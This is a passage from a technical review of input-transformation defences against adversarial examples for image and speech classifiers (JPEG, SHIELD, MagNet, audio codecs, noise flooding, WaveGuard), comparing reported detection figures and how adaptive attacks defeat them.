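In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied FGSM, a single-step attack, to the ImageNet validation photographs and saved the results as JPEG files at quality 75. Their classifier, OverFeat, labelled 58% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| Budget (brightness levels) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
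|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a "rock crab" with probability 0.93 after a change of one level. Compression brought the probability of "agama" back to 0.96. After a change of 10 levels, compression rarely helped, and the classifier gave the original label an average probability of 0.04 both before and after compression.

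Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that compression works because image collections consist of JPEG files. A perturbation probably moves an image away from the set of images that JPEG can produce, and compressing it again moves it back. To test whether any change of the same size would work as well, they took the change that JPEG had made to each attacked image, randomly shuffled its values across the image and added the result instead. Accuracy was 7%, compared with 23% for untreated attacked images, so the direction of JPEG's change matters. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because shuffling turns the change into speckle that may confuse the classifier, and they didn't report how the same speckle affects clean photographs.

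Das and colleagues tried more attacks and filters on the same 50,000 photographs with a newer classifier. Their system, SHIELD, compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. It then takes a vote among four classifiers, each retrained on images compressed at one of those qualities. The table gives accuracy in per cent. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel by up to 4 levels, and the attacker in these tests was static.

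| Filter | No attack | CW L2 | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 73.92 | 73.88 | 57.86 | 46.66 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 71.05 | 70.44 | 70.42 | 60.09 | 51.06 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

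Das and colleagues claim that their methods eliminate up to 98% of such attacks. That figure is the share of lost accuracy that JPEG compression recovered against DeepFool. Against FGSM, the best JPEG setting recovered 65% and SHIELD recovered 71%.

Even JPEG compression at quality 100, which barely alters an image, undid nearly all the CW and DeepFool attacks. Both attacks stop just past the class boundary, where nearly any disturbance can undo them. Das and colleagues also ran CW at confidence 0, its weakest setting, because higher settings took too long to compute. The results for BIM and FGSM are more informative. Stronger compression helped against these two attacks but lowered accuracy on benign photographs by up to eight points.

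SHIELD's own figures are also too favourable. In a follow-up paper, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), who included several of SHIELD's designers, found that the original test code cropped every image before classifying it, but the attacks were designed without taking the cropping into account. They concluded that the cropping was responsible for a significant part of the reported robustness.

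These numbers set a lower limit on false alarms but don't measure recall. If a detector flagged every photograph whose label changed under JPEG at quality 20, it would flag at least 7.9% of benign photographs, because accuracy on them fell by that much. At quality 80 the minimum is 1.4%. The true rates would be higher, since some photographs change from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one.

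### Detection with a filter fitted to each image

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) measured detection in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*. Their detector classifies an image and a filtered copy, and flags the image if the two labels differ. It uses no probability threshold. The filter's strength varies with the image, because a setting coarse enough to clean a handwritten digit would ruin a photograph.

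Liang and colleagues measure an image's complexity by the entropy of its pixel values, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image split evenly between black and white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. The filter rounds the image to two levels if its entropy is below 4, to four levels if it is between 4 and 5, and to six levels if it is above 5. Above 5, it also averages each pixel with its neighbours in a cross-shaped window seven pixels wide, then keeps either the rounded or the smoothed value for each pixel, whichever is closer to the original. They tuned the filter on FGSM alone, then tested it on other images against FGSM, DeepFool and CW.

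On 21,673 adversarial images and as many benign ones, they report a precision of 97.81%, a recall of 95.00% and an F1 of 96.39%, with 2.13% of benign images flagged. These overall figures mostly describe handwritten digits, which made up 80% of the test. Adding up their results separately for each collection gives a different picture for photographs:

| Collection | Adversarial images | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
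|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 17,375 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 4,298 | 93.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% | 6.9% |
| Both | 21,673 | 97.8% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 2.1% |

The photographs showed only zebras, pandas and cabs, so even the middle row is based on a narrow sample. The count of 21,673 also makes the sample look larger than it is, because it comes from repeated attacks on fewer than 6,000 originals. Liang and colleagues used the same 1,000 digits for six versions of CW, for example, and counted the benign digits again each time.

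FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on photographs, as it was for feature squeezing. When Liang and colleagues let it change pixels by up to two brightness levels instead of one, recall fell from 89.6% to 78.9%. The detector caught every photograph altered by CW, but they raised CW's confidence setting only to 4. Sharma and Chen needed a setting of about 50 for CW to evade feature squeezing reliably on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues left out attacks such as CW L0, which change a few pixels by a lot, and concede that a filter can hardly remove such large changes without spoiling the picture.

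They also report that the filter recovers the correct label for 94.16% of the adversarial images that the detector flagged. It recovers the correct label for 89.5% of all adversarial images.

To test an adaptive attacker, Liang and colleagues modified the CW attack so that it accepted an image only if the filtered copy received the same wrong label. The modified attack succeeded on 67.37% of about 1,000 digits. They consider this promising because adaptive attacks on several earlier detectors had succeeded nearly every time. But the attack, as they describe it, only checks whether the labels agree and doesn't use the filter to guide its search, so one that did could well succeed more often. They tried no adaptive attack on photographs and don't report the size of the changes to the digits, so it is hard to say how much harder the detector makes an attacker's task.

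### Why a missing gradient gives little protection

JPEG's rounding maps a range of coefficient values to a single value. In the row of coefficients above, every value of the fourth coefficient between 12 and 36 becomes 24, so the gradient is zero, as with bit-depth reduction. Das and colleagues count this among JPEG's advantages, and SHIELD's random choice of quality is meant to make the gradient even harder for an attacker to estimate.

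Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that keep a model from revealing meaningful gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes. A step such as rounding can make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, random choices can make it vary between runs, and a long chain of repeated network evaluations can make it vanish or explode.

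In each case the adversarial examples still exist. The defence only blocks one way of finding them, and the attacker can get a usable direction by other means. Over a long enough range, the rounded coefficient rises by as much as the original one, so the attacker can run the real compression to get the model's output but compute the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Das and colleagues describe this approach, which relies on a compressed photograph looking much like the original. They also describe a method by Shin and Song, who replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth function that nearly matches it and sought perturbations that work at several quality settings. In 2018 Das and colleagues noted that Shin and Song had only preliminary results on 1,000 images, and doubted that the method would work against SHIELD's added randomness.

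SHIELD divides a photograph into about 1,400 blocks and compresses each at one of four randomly chosen quality settings. An attacker doesn't need to guess which of the enormous number of combinations will be used, only to find a change that raises the model's error on average over the random choices. Such a change will usually work for whichever combination comes up. Random choices would protect well only if a change that fools the model at one setting tended to fail at the others, and the four settings are too similar for that.

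Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed attack techniques for all three kinds of gradient masking. They tested these on nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

For JPEG, the follow-up by Cornelius and colleagues settles most of the doubt about SHIELD. Their attack used Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG and averaged over only four copies of the whole image, one for each quality, without modelling the individual blocks. It replaced the vote with the average of the four classifiers' outputs. It had a budget of 16 brightness levels and aimed for the class that the model rated least likely, the hardest target. Without an attack, SHIELD labelled 63.3% of the photographs correctly in their set-up.

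| What the attacker knows | Accuracy | Attacks that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier design only (static) | 38.1% | 0% |
| Design and defence, but no trained classifier | 21.4% | 0% |
| Design, defence and one of the four classifiers | 20.3% | above 0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

When the attacker had full knowledge, SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 photographs correctly (1.7%). Training the four classifiers separately from scratch, so that they had less in common, lowered the targeted success rate to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%. The attack budget was four times the one in the table of SHIELD's original results, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare directly. The larger budget can't explain the fall in accuracy from 38.1% to 1.7%, though, because it was the same in both rows.

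These results again concern labels. A detector that compared the original photograph with a compressed copy might do better than the second row suggests, because those attacks produced wrong labels that the attacker hadn't chosen, which may well change with compression. The detector would have less change to detect against the attack in the last row, because a photograph that yields the attacker's chosen class under a random mix of qualities is likely to yield it at any single quality too, and the attacker can add the uncompressed photograph to the average.

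### MagNet: a trained network as the filter

JPEG and median filters treat every image alike. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) instead trained a filter on the kind of image it would clean. Their filter is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a simpler internal representation. They trained it only on benign images, so it should reproduce a normal image of a digit well and an adversarial one badly.

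MagNet uses the autoencoder in three ways. One detector measures the distance between the image x and its copy ae(x), and flags the image if the distance is too large. A second detector works like feature squeezing and compares the classifier's probabilities P for the image with its probabilities Q for the copy. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

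KL(P, M) is the sum over all classes of P log(P/M), and it is 0 when P and M are identical. If no detector flags the image, a "reformer" passes the autoencoder's copy to the classifier instead of the original, in the hope that copying has removed any small perturbation that remains. Meng and Chen set the thresholds using only benign images.

The second detector addresses a problem that also affects feature squeezing. When a classifier is very sure, its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that they barely reflect large differences in its raw scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong one leads by 20 points in the raw scores for the image but by only 10 in those for the copy. The wrong class then has probabilities of 0.999999998 and 0.99995, which are practically equal. To make such differences visible, Meng and Chen divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before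 converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73.

Meng and Chen report that MagNet's accuracy on MNIST is above 99% for nine of ten attacks when the attacker is static. This figure combines detection with recovery, because they count an adversarial image as handled if MagNet either flags it or classifies it correctly. When Xu and colleagues measured detection alone, MagNet did well on MNIST but caught only about half of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

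In Meng and Chen's own test, an attacker who knew everything about MagNet fooled its reformer every time, and they didn't claim that it could withstand such an attacker. They proposed keeping part of the defence secret by training many different autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or even each image. An attacker who knew the design but not the trained parameters would then have to fool all the autoencoders at once. In this setting, MagNet's accuracy against CW attacks rose from 0% to 80%.

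Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet without using its parameters. They trained their own autoencoders, built images that got past all of them, and then tried those images on a separately trained MagNet.

| Collection | Defence | Targeted success | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
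| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The comparison with a cipher fails because adversarial examples transfer between networks that have learned the same task from similar data, whereas a message encrypted under one key doesn't help an attacker with another key. Attackers did have to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10 to get past MagNet. The CIFAR-10 changes were still smaller than the 0.601 that He and colleagues needed to get past an early version of feature squeezing, though the classifiers and targets differed. The CIFAR-10 result is also less certain because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild that version of MagNet from its published description, as the released code didn't include it.

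A trained filter also has a weakness that JPEG lacks, because it is a neural network that an attacker can fool directly. Carlini and Wagner found this weakness in APE-GAN, a similar filter that other researchers had trained to turn adversarial images back into normal ones. Their adversarial digits had an average L2 distance of 4.3 from the originals. APE-GAN increased the average distance to 5.8 and darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn.

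### Correcting the label after an alarm

For some systems, detecting an adversarial image is not enough. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe a car that detects tampering with a stop sign. If the car discards the image, it fails to stop. If it stops whenever it detects tampering, it may also stop at an altered speed-limit sign, where stopping is dangerous.

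A filter such as MagNet's reformer can supply the missing label, but filtering every image also distorts the benign ones. Morimoto and colleagues therefore use a separate detector and correct only the images it flags. They attack each flagged image a second time, pushing it away from its current class until the label changes, and take the new label as the true one. The method needs no training, and it has no strength setting because it continues until the label changes. If the detector flags a benign image by mistake, the method will therefore nearly always give it a wrong label.

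The method depends on the same fragility as the filters do. Morimoto and colleagues therefore expect it to work less well on images farther from the boundary, which attacks without access to the model's gradients often produce, and against attacks that target a class the model had considered unlikely. They still report consistent corrections across up to seven attacks on images and speech, and more stable results than with input transformations.

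## Six audio transformations and a vote: the 93.5% precision result

For speech, the simplest transformation detector compresses a recording and flags it if the recognised word changes. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tested this approach with six transformations, including two codecs made for internet phone calls, and then combined all six results by voting. The best voting rule had 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall. Both figures come from one attack on one small model, and the attack's stopping condition explains much of the result.

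### A genetic attack on a ten-word model

The target was the Speech Commands model, a small neural network that sorts one-second clips into twelve classes: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go", silence and unknown. Its accuracy is about 90%. Rajaratnam and colleagues chose it because automated telephone menus use similar small-vocabulary models.

The attack comes from Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?* The model first converts the waveform into a summary of its frequencies, and they saw no efficient way to compute a gradient through that step. Their attack therefore uses only the probabilities that the model returns. It is a genetic search:

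1. Make many copies of the recording, each with random noise on some of its samples.
2. Score each copy by the probability that the model gives to the attacker's word.
3. If the attacker's word is already the top label for the best copy, stop.
4. Otherwise pick pairs of copies, favouring high scores, and mix each pair into a new copy.
5. Occasionally add more random noise to the new copies, then go back to step 2.

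The noise affects only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample moves by more than 255 steps, under 1% of the largest value the file can hold. Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn each of 500 recordings into each of the nine other words. They succeeded 87% of the time within 500 rounds, with a median time of 37 seconds. When 23 listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

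Step 3 matters most for detection because it ends the search as soon as the attacker's word becomes the top prediction. The finished clips therefore lie just past the class boundary, like the DeepFool images that even the mildest JPEG compression undid.

Rajaratnam and colleagues ran this attack 20 times for each of the 90 pairs of original and target words, which gave 1,800 adversarial clips. They added 1,800 randomly chosen benign clips.

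### What the six transformations do to speech

MP3, a general-purpose audio format like AAC, discards sounds it estimates a listener can't hear. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) cites the hypothesis that this makes MP3 a good defence, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed will put the noise in the inaudible parts of the audio.

Speex, a codec for internet calls, works from a model of the human voice. It predicts each sample s[n] from the p samples before it,

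s[n] ≈ a₁·s[n−1] + a₂·s[n−2] + … + aₚ·s[n−p]

and chooses new weights a for every short stretch of sound. The weights roughly describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The encoder then searches a codebook for the signal that comes closest to the original speech when it passes through this artificial vocal tract. The comparison tolerates more error at some frequencies than at others, according to how noticeable the error would be. The receiver rebuilds the speech from the weights and the codebook entry, so a voice comes through well and other kinds of noise come through badly. Opus is the successor to Speex, and the chat application Discord uses it. It builds on a similar linear-prediction codec from Skype.

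The band-pass filter removes frequencies below and above the range of human speech. The last transformation pans the sound, changing the volumes of the left and right channels as if the speaker stood to one side, and lengthens the clip by 1%. At 16,000 samples a second, that adds 160 samples to a one-second clip. Unlike the other five, this transformation isn't designed to remove anything from the recording.

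Rajaratnam and colleagues don't give the codecs' bit rates or the filter's cut-off frequencies, so nobody can rebuild their detector exactly.

### Each transformation on its own

Each single detector flags a clip if its transformation changes the model's top label, so it needs no threshold. The test had equal numbers of adversarial and benign clips, so the false positive rates below follow from the reported precision and recall.

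| Transformation | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 0.573 | 1.1% |
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 0.806 | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 0.876 | 4.3% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 0.877 | 4.8% |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 0.886 | 3.6% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 0.910 | 6.0% |

The band-pass filter has the highest precision only because it rarely changes any label, benign or adversarial. Filtering appeared to work much better in a student project that Rajaratnam and colleagues cite, where a low-pass filter restored the original text for 90% of Carlini and Wagner's recordings. The results may differ because the two attacks put their noise at different frequencies.

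Panning and lengthening did about as well as Opus. This suggests that the codecs work more by disrupting clips that almost any change would disrupt than by removing hidden noise. MP3's ranking of fifth out of six also supports this, since MP3 is the format most directly expected to remove inaudible noise.

### How many votes should raise the alarm

Rajaratnam and colleagues then combined the six detectors. Their majority vote flags a clip as adversarial even on a tie, so three of six votes are enough. They also tried every vote threshold on a training set of 900 adversarial and 900 benign clips, and kept the one with the highest F1, which was two votes. They tested the trained detectors on the remaining 900 clips of each kind.

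| Way of combining | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes (majority) | 96.1% | 88.1% | 0.919 | 3.6% |
| Two votes (learned) | 93.5% | 91.2% | 0.924 | 6.3% |
| Largest L1 distance | 76.9% | 92.4% | 0.840 | 27.8% |
| Random forest | 86.7% | 94.4% | 0.904 | 14.5% |
| Adaptive boosting | 86.7% | 93.0% | 0.898 | 14.3% |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 88.3% | 94.4% | 0.913 | 12.5% |

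For every 900 attacks and 900 benign clips, requiring two votes instead of three catches about 28 more attacks and flags about 25 more benign clips, so slightly more than half of the extra alarms are real. F1 improves, but that depends on the test having as many attacks as benign clips.

The L1 detector flagged more than a quarter of the benign clips. Like feature squeezing, it scores a clip by the largest distance between the model's output probabilities before and after a transformation. Unlike a vote, this score can be raised by a single outlying transformation or by a large shift in probabilities that leaves the top label unchanged.

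The last three rows use collections of decision trees, which classify a clip through a series of yes-or-no questions about its numbers. Here the numbers were all 84 probabilities, from twelve classes for the original and each of its six copies. Rajaratnam and colleagues also tried a shorter list with one number per class,

Sᵢ = Σ |rᵢ − pᵢ|,

where rᵢ is the probability of class i for the original, pᵢ is its probability for a transformed copy, and the sum runs over the six copies. This hides which transformation caused a change, and all three kinds of tree did worse with it, at 79% to 84% precision and 82% to 87% recall.

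The trees that used all 84 probabilities caught more attacks than the votes but raised at least twice as many false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues suspect that there were too few training clips for so many inputs. They also expect trees to adapt less easily than votes to a different attack, because trees rely heavily on their training data.

### How much the vote adds to Speex

The two-vote rule has an F1 of 0.924 and Speex alone has 0.910. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Speex figure comes from all 1,800 adversarial clips and the two-vote figure from 900 of them. If the samples were independent, the difference of 0.014 would have a standard error of about 0.008, so chance could account for much of it. In these results, the vote detects 24 more attacks per 900 and flags three or four more benign clips. It also needs seven model runs per clip, while Speex alone needs two.

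There is a better case for the three-vote rule. The rule catches about as many attacks as Speex with 40% fewer false alarms. It raises the same share of false alarms as panning and lengthening but catches 88.1% of attacks instead of 82.4%.

If the six detectors made independent errors, their individual rates imply that the two-vote rule would catch 99.7% of attacks and flag 2.2% of benign clips. It actually caught 91.2% and flagged 6.3%. The transformations evidently fail on the same clips, even though a codec, a filter and a change of volume distort sound in different ways.

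Failed attacks may explain many of the shared misses. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) describes a second detector, built by two of the same researchers in the same year. They generated 1,800 clips by the same method and dropped the 128 that the model still labelled correctly. The first study counted all 1,800 of its clips. If about 7% of them were also failures, the transformations had no wrong label to change in those clips, and undetected clips were often harmless. If the two-vote rule also flagged none of the failures, its recall on successful attacks would be about 98%.

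### The clips that the detector gets wrong

Rajaratnam and colleagues examined the two-vote rule's mistakes. The model had correctly recognised only 40.4% of the benign clips that the rule flagged, compared with 92.7% of those it left alone.

By these percentages, the detector flagged about 57 of 900 benign clips, and the model had already misclassified about 34 of those. The detector flagged about 35% of the benign clips that the model got wrong and about 3% of those it got right. It therefore responds partly to the model's uncertainty, whether an attack or a mumbled word caused it. In a telephone menu that responds to an alarm by asking the caller to repeat the word, more than half of the false alarms would prevent a mistake.

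Rajaratnam and colleagues compared the average frequency of each adversarial clip with that of its clean original. The attack had raised it by an average of 1,176 Hz in the clips the detector caught and 988 Hz in those it missed. They conclude that more of the noise in the missed clips lies at the low frequencies of speech, where a transformation can hardly disturb it without also damaging the speech.

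This difference is small but, according to a statistical test, unlikely to be due to chance. The rises varied from clip to clip by about 500 Hz in both groups, so frequency alone would be a poor predictor of which clips escape detection. The missed group may also contain many failed attacks, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. Still, an attacker could try to evade detection by putting the noise into the speech range, though Rajaratnam and colleagues think that listeners would then notice it more easily.

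### Flooding a clip with noise

The detector by Rajaratnam and Kalita adds noise instead of trying to remove it. It adds a random whole number between −50 and 50 to every sample and runs the model again. If the label stays the same, it widens the range to between −100 and 100, and continues in steps of 50 until the label changes or the noise reaches a set maximum. The noise level at which the label changes is the clip's flooding score. An adversarial clip just past the class boundary should need little noise to change its label, so the detector flags clips with scores below a threshold learned from training data.

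They repeated this with noise limited to each of four frequency bands, then combined the five scores. The test set had 856 adversarial clips, all of which fooled the model, and 900 benign ones. The false positive rates can again be calculated from the other figures.

| Noise | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 89.8% | 93.1% | 0.914 | 10.1% |
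| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 0.913 | 11.9% |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 0.905 | 11.7% |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 0.893 | 14.0% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 0.865 | 19.1% |
| Four votes of five (learned) | 90.8% | 92.2% | 0.915 | 8.9% |
| Extreme gradient boosting on all five | 91.8% | 93.5% | 0.926 | 7.9% |

High-frequency noise worked worst, although it might be expected to disrupt the attack while sparing the speech. Limiting the noise to one band gave no clear gain over noise at all frequencies.

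Rajaratnam and Kalita report that their boosted combination outperformed earlier audio defences, but its F1 of 0.926 is only 0.002 above that of the six-transformation vote. They also excluded failed attacks, which the earlier test counted as misses. If both tests had excluded them, the vote might well have scored higher. The vote also flagged fewer benign clips (6.3% against 7.9%). Flooding is slower too, since each of the five scores can take many runs of the model.

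Adding noise once has much of the same effect. In *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) ran the genetic attack on the same kind of keyword model and measured how often the model still output the attacker's word after they added noise.

| Noise intensity | Attacks that still succeed | Accuracy on benign clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% |
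| 10 | 52.5% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 93.4% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 92.0% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 88.8% |

At an intensity of 200, the label changed for at least 95% of the attacks that had worked, so a detector that looked for a changed label would have caught that share. It would also have flagged at least 3% of benign clips, since accuracy on them fell by three points. These results come from a different group and agree well with the 2018 results. But Dong and colleagues used the same attack on single words, so their results confirm only that these clips are fragile.

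### The same codecs against stronger attacks

Rajaratnam and colleagues didn't test their detectors against adaptive attackers, and they concede that the detectors may do poorly against them. They used an ensemble because an attacker who knows of one transformation can optimise against it. But they cite He and colleagues' successful attack on feature squeezing, and claim only that an ensemble may add marginal security.

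High scores on this one attack are also not hard to get. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, a survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), describes a neural network that another group trained to recognise the attack's clips directly, which detected them with nearly 100% accuracy. Huynh and colleagues point out that such classifiers need separate training for each threat. They also doubt that the genetic attack would work well on newer speech recognisers.

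Later researchers have tested the codecs more than the vote, and they measured how often a model recovered the right answer instead of how often it detected an attack. The most useful comparison is in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which uses a model that identifies which of ten known people is speaking. The table shows how often the model named the right speaker when the attacker didn't know about the transformation.

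| Transformation | FAKEBOB | SirenAttack | CW L2, confidence 0 | CW L2, confidence 50 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 18.7% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Band-pass filter | 58.5% | 76.8% | 79.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MP3 | 71.1% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 0–0.1% |
| AAC | 76.4% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 8.1% | 1.8–2.8% |
| Opus | 87.5% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 14.1–23.3% |
| Speex | 87.9% | 89.0% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 6.6–21.8% |

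Like the genetic attack, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack need only the model's outputs and stop once they succeed. Against FAKEBOB, the five transformations rank in the same order as in the 2018 study, from Speex down to the band-pass filter. PGD follows the gradient in small steps, much as BIM does, and keeps strengthening the attack after the label has changed. The ranges in the PGD column cover runs of 10 to 100 steps.

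Loudness doesn't explain the difference, because the noise from a 10-step PGD attack was slightly quieter than FAKEBOB's (32.8 decibels below the speech, compared with 31.4). But the wrong speaker led by about 46 points in the model's raw scores after PGD, and by about 0.1 after FAKEBOB. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to early stopping.

Detection doesn't require recovery, so these rates are lower limits on what a label-change detector would catch. Its recall against PGD could be well above 22%. The genetic attack gives no evidence either way because it never produces such confident examples.

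Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, found even less recovery for whole sentences. They wanted audio puzzles that people can solve but speech recognisers can't, so they used PGD to add noise to 500 recordings until DeepSpeech transcribed none of them correctly. The noise could change each sample by up to 350 steps, not far above the genetic attack's 255. After compression with MP3, AAC, Opus or Speex, DeepSpeech still transcribed none correctly, and its word error rate stayed at 99% or higher. People solved 74% of the noisy puzzles, compared with 85% of clean ones.

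## WaveGuard: speech compression tested against an informed attacker

Hussain and colleagues presented WaveGuard, a detector for adversarial speech, at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Unlike Rajaratnam and colleagues, they tested their detector against adaptive attackers. WaveGuard measures the character error rate between the transcripts of a recording and one transformed copy. It needs no vote over codecs and works with any speech recogniser without retraining. Two of the five transformations they tried held up far better than the rest against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

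In one WaveGuard example, the speaker says "this is no place for you", but the attacker's noise makes Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, output "hey google". Lingvo transcribes the transformed copy correctly. Turning "hey google" into the original sentence takes 19 character edits, and the longer transcript has 24 characters, so the character error rate is 19/24, or 0.79. This exceeds the threshold of 0.48 for this transformation, so WaveGuard flags the recording.

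In another example, the attacker wants the recording transcribed as "hey google cancel my medical appointment". The copy rounded to fewer volume levels is transcribed as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That is 6 edits over 43 characters, a rate of 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.26 for rounding, so rounding missed the attack. The other four transformations caught it.

### Five ways to transform a recording

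Three of the transformations are simple signal processing:

- Downsampling keeps 6,000 samples a second instead of 16,000, then fills in the gaps by interpolation. At 6,000 samples a second, a recording can't represent frequencies above 3,000 Hz.
- Quantisation rounds each sample from 16 bits to 6. That leaves 64 levels, about 1,024 steps apart on the original scale.
- Shelf filtering turns high and low frequencies down instead of removing them. It finds the recording's typical centre frequency and turns down everything below a tenth of it or above one and a half times it. For a centre of 1,600 Hz, the limits would be 160 and 2,400 Hz.

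The other two reduce the recording to a description of how it would sound to a person, then build a new waveform from that description.

Mel-spectrogram inversion cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, discarding the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. It then merges the frequencies into 80 bands, spaced to match human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each band's strength. To rebuild the sound, it estimates the strength of the individual frequencies from the 80 bands and searches for phases that fit together across neighbouring slices. Hussain and colleagues found that these two estimation steps distort the waveform enough to change the Mel features that many recognisers use.

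Linear predictive coding (LPC) uses the same model of the voice as Speex, here with the prediction error written out as e(n):

x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + aₚ·x(n−p) + e(n)

This error, called the excitation, represents the pulses or hiss that the speaker sends through the vocal tract. For each 25-millisecond window, WaveGuard chooses the 20 weights that minimize the average of e(n)². Speex also sends an approximation of the excitation, but WaveGuard discards the excitation and passes random noise through the filter instead. A new window starts every 200 samples, so 20 weights replace each 200 samples. The attacker's noise can affect the copy only by changing those weights, which also carry the sounds of speech.

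Hussain and colleagues used fixed settings for the filter. For each of the other transformations, they tried several compression strengths against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and kept those that worked well. Detection mostly got worse at the weakest and strongest settings, because weak compression leaves the attack intact and strong compression garbles benign speech too.

### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

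The recordings were the first 100 clips of the Common Voice test set, which Carlini and Wagner had also used. Hussain and colleagues made an adversarial version of each clip with each of four attacks. The first was Carlini and Wagner's. The second, an untargeted attack that Hussain's team had helped to develop, adds one fixed noise to any recording. The other two came from Yao Qin and colleagues and targeted Lingvo. One hides the noise where louder speech masks it, and the other makes noise that still works when played in a room.

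The table gives the share of clips, adversarial and benign together, that WaveGuard classified correctly.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner (DeepSpeech) | Universal, untargeted (DeepSpeech) | Qin, hidden (Lingvo) | Qin, robust (Lingvo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 88% | 99% | 95% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
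| LPC | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Optimising the robust attack against simulated rooms didn't make it resistant to these transformations. It was also the least reliable of the targeted attacks, producing the exact target phrase for only 47% of the clips.

WaveGuard's accuracy combines results on benign clips and attacks, which obscures how many untargeted attacks it missed. Mel inversion and LPC each made no errors in the first column, so they passed all 100 benign clips. The second column uses the same benign clips and thresholds, so all its errors are missed attacks. Mel inversion therefore caught 84 of the 100 untargeted attacks and LPC caught 66. About 19% of these attacks had not garbled the transcript enough to meet the researchers' own criterion. If those clips stayed in the test, they could account for all 16 attacks that Mel inversion missed, but not for all 34 that LPC missed.

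WaveGuard adds a modest amount of processing time. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took about 2.5 seconds per clip, Mel inversion 0.6 seconds and LPC 0.8 seconds. The two transcriptions can run in parallel.

### An attacker who knows everything

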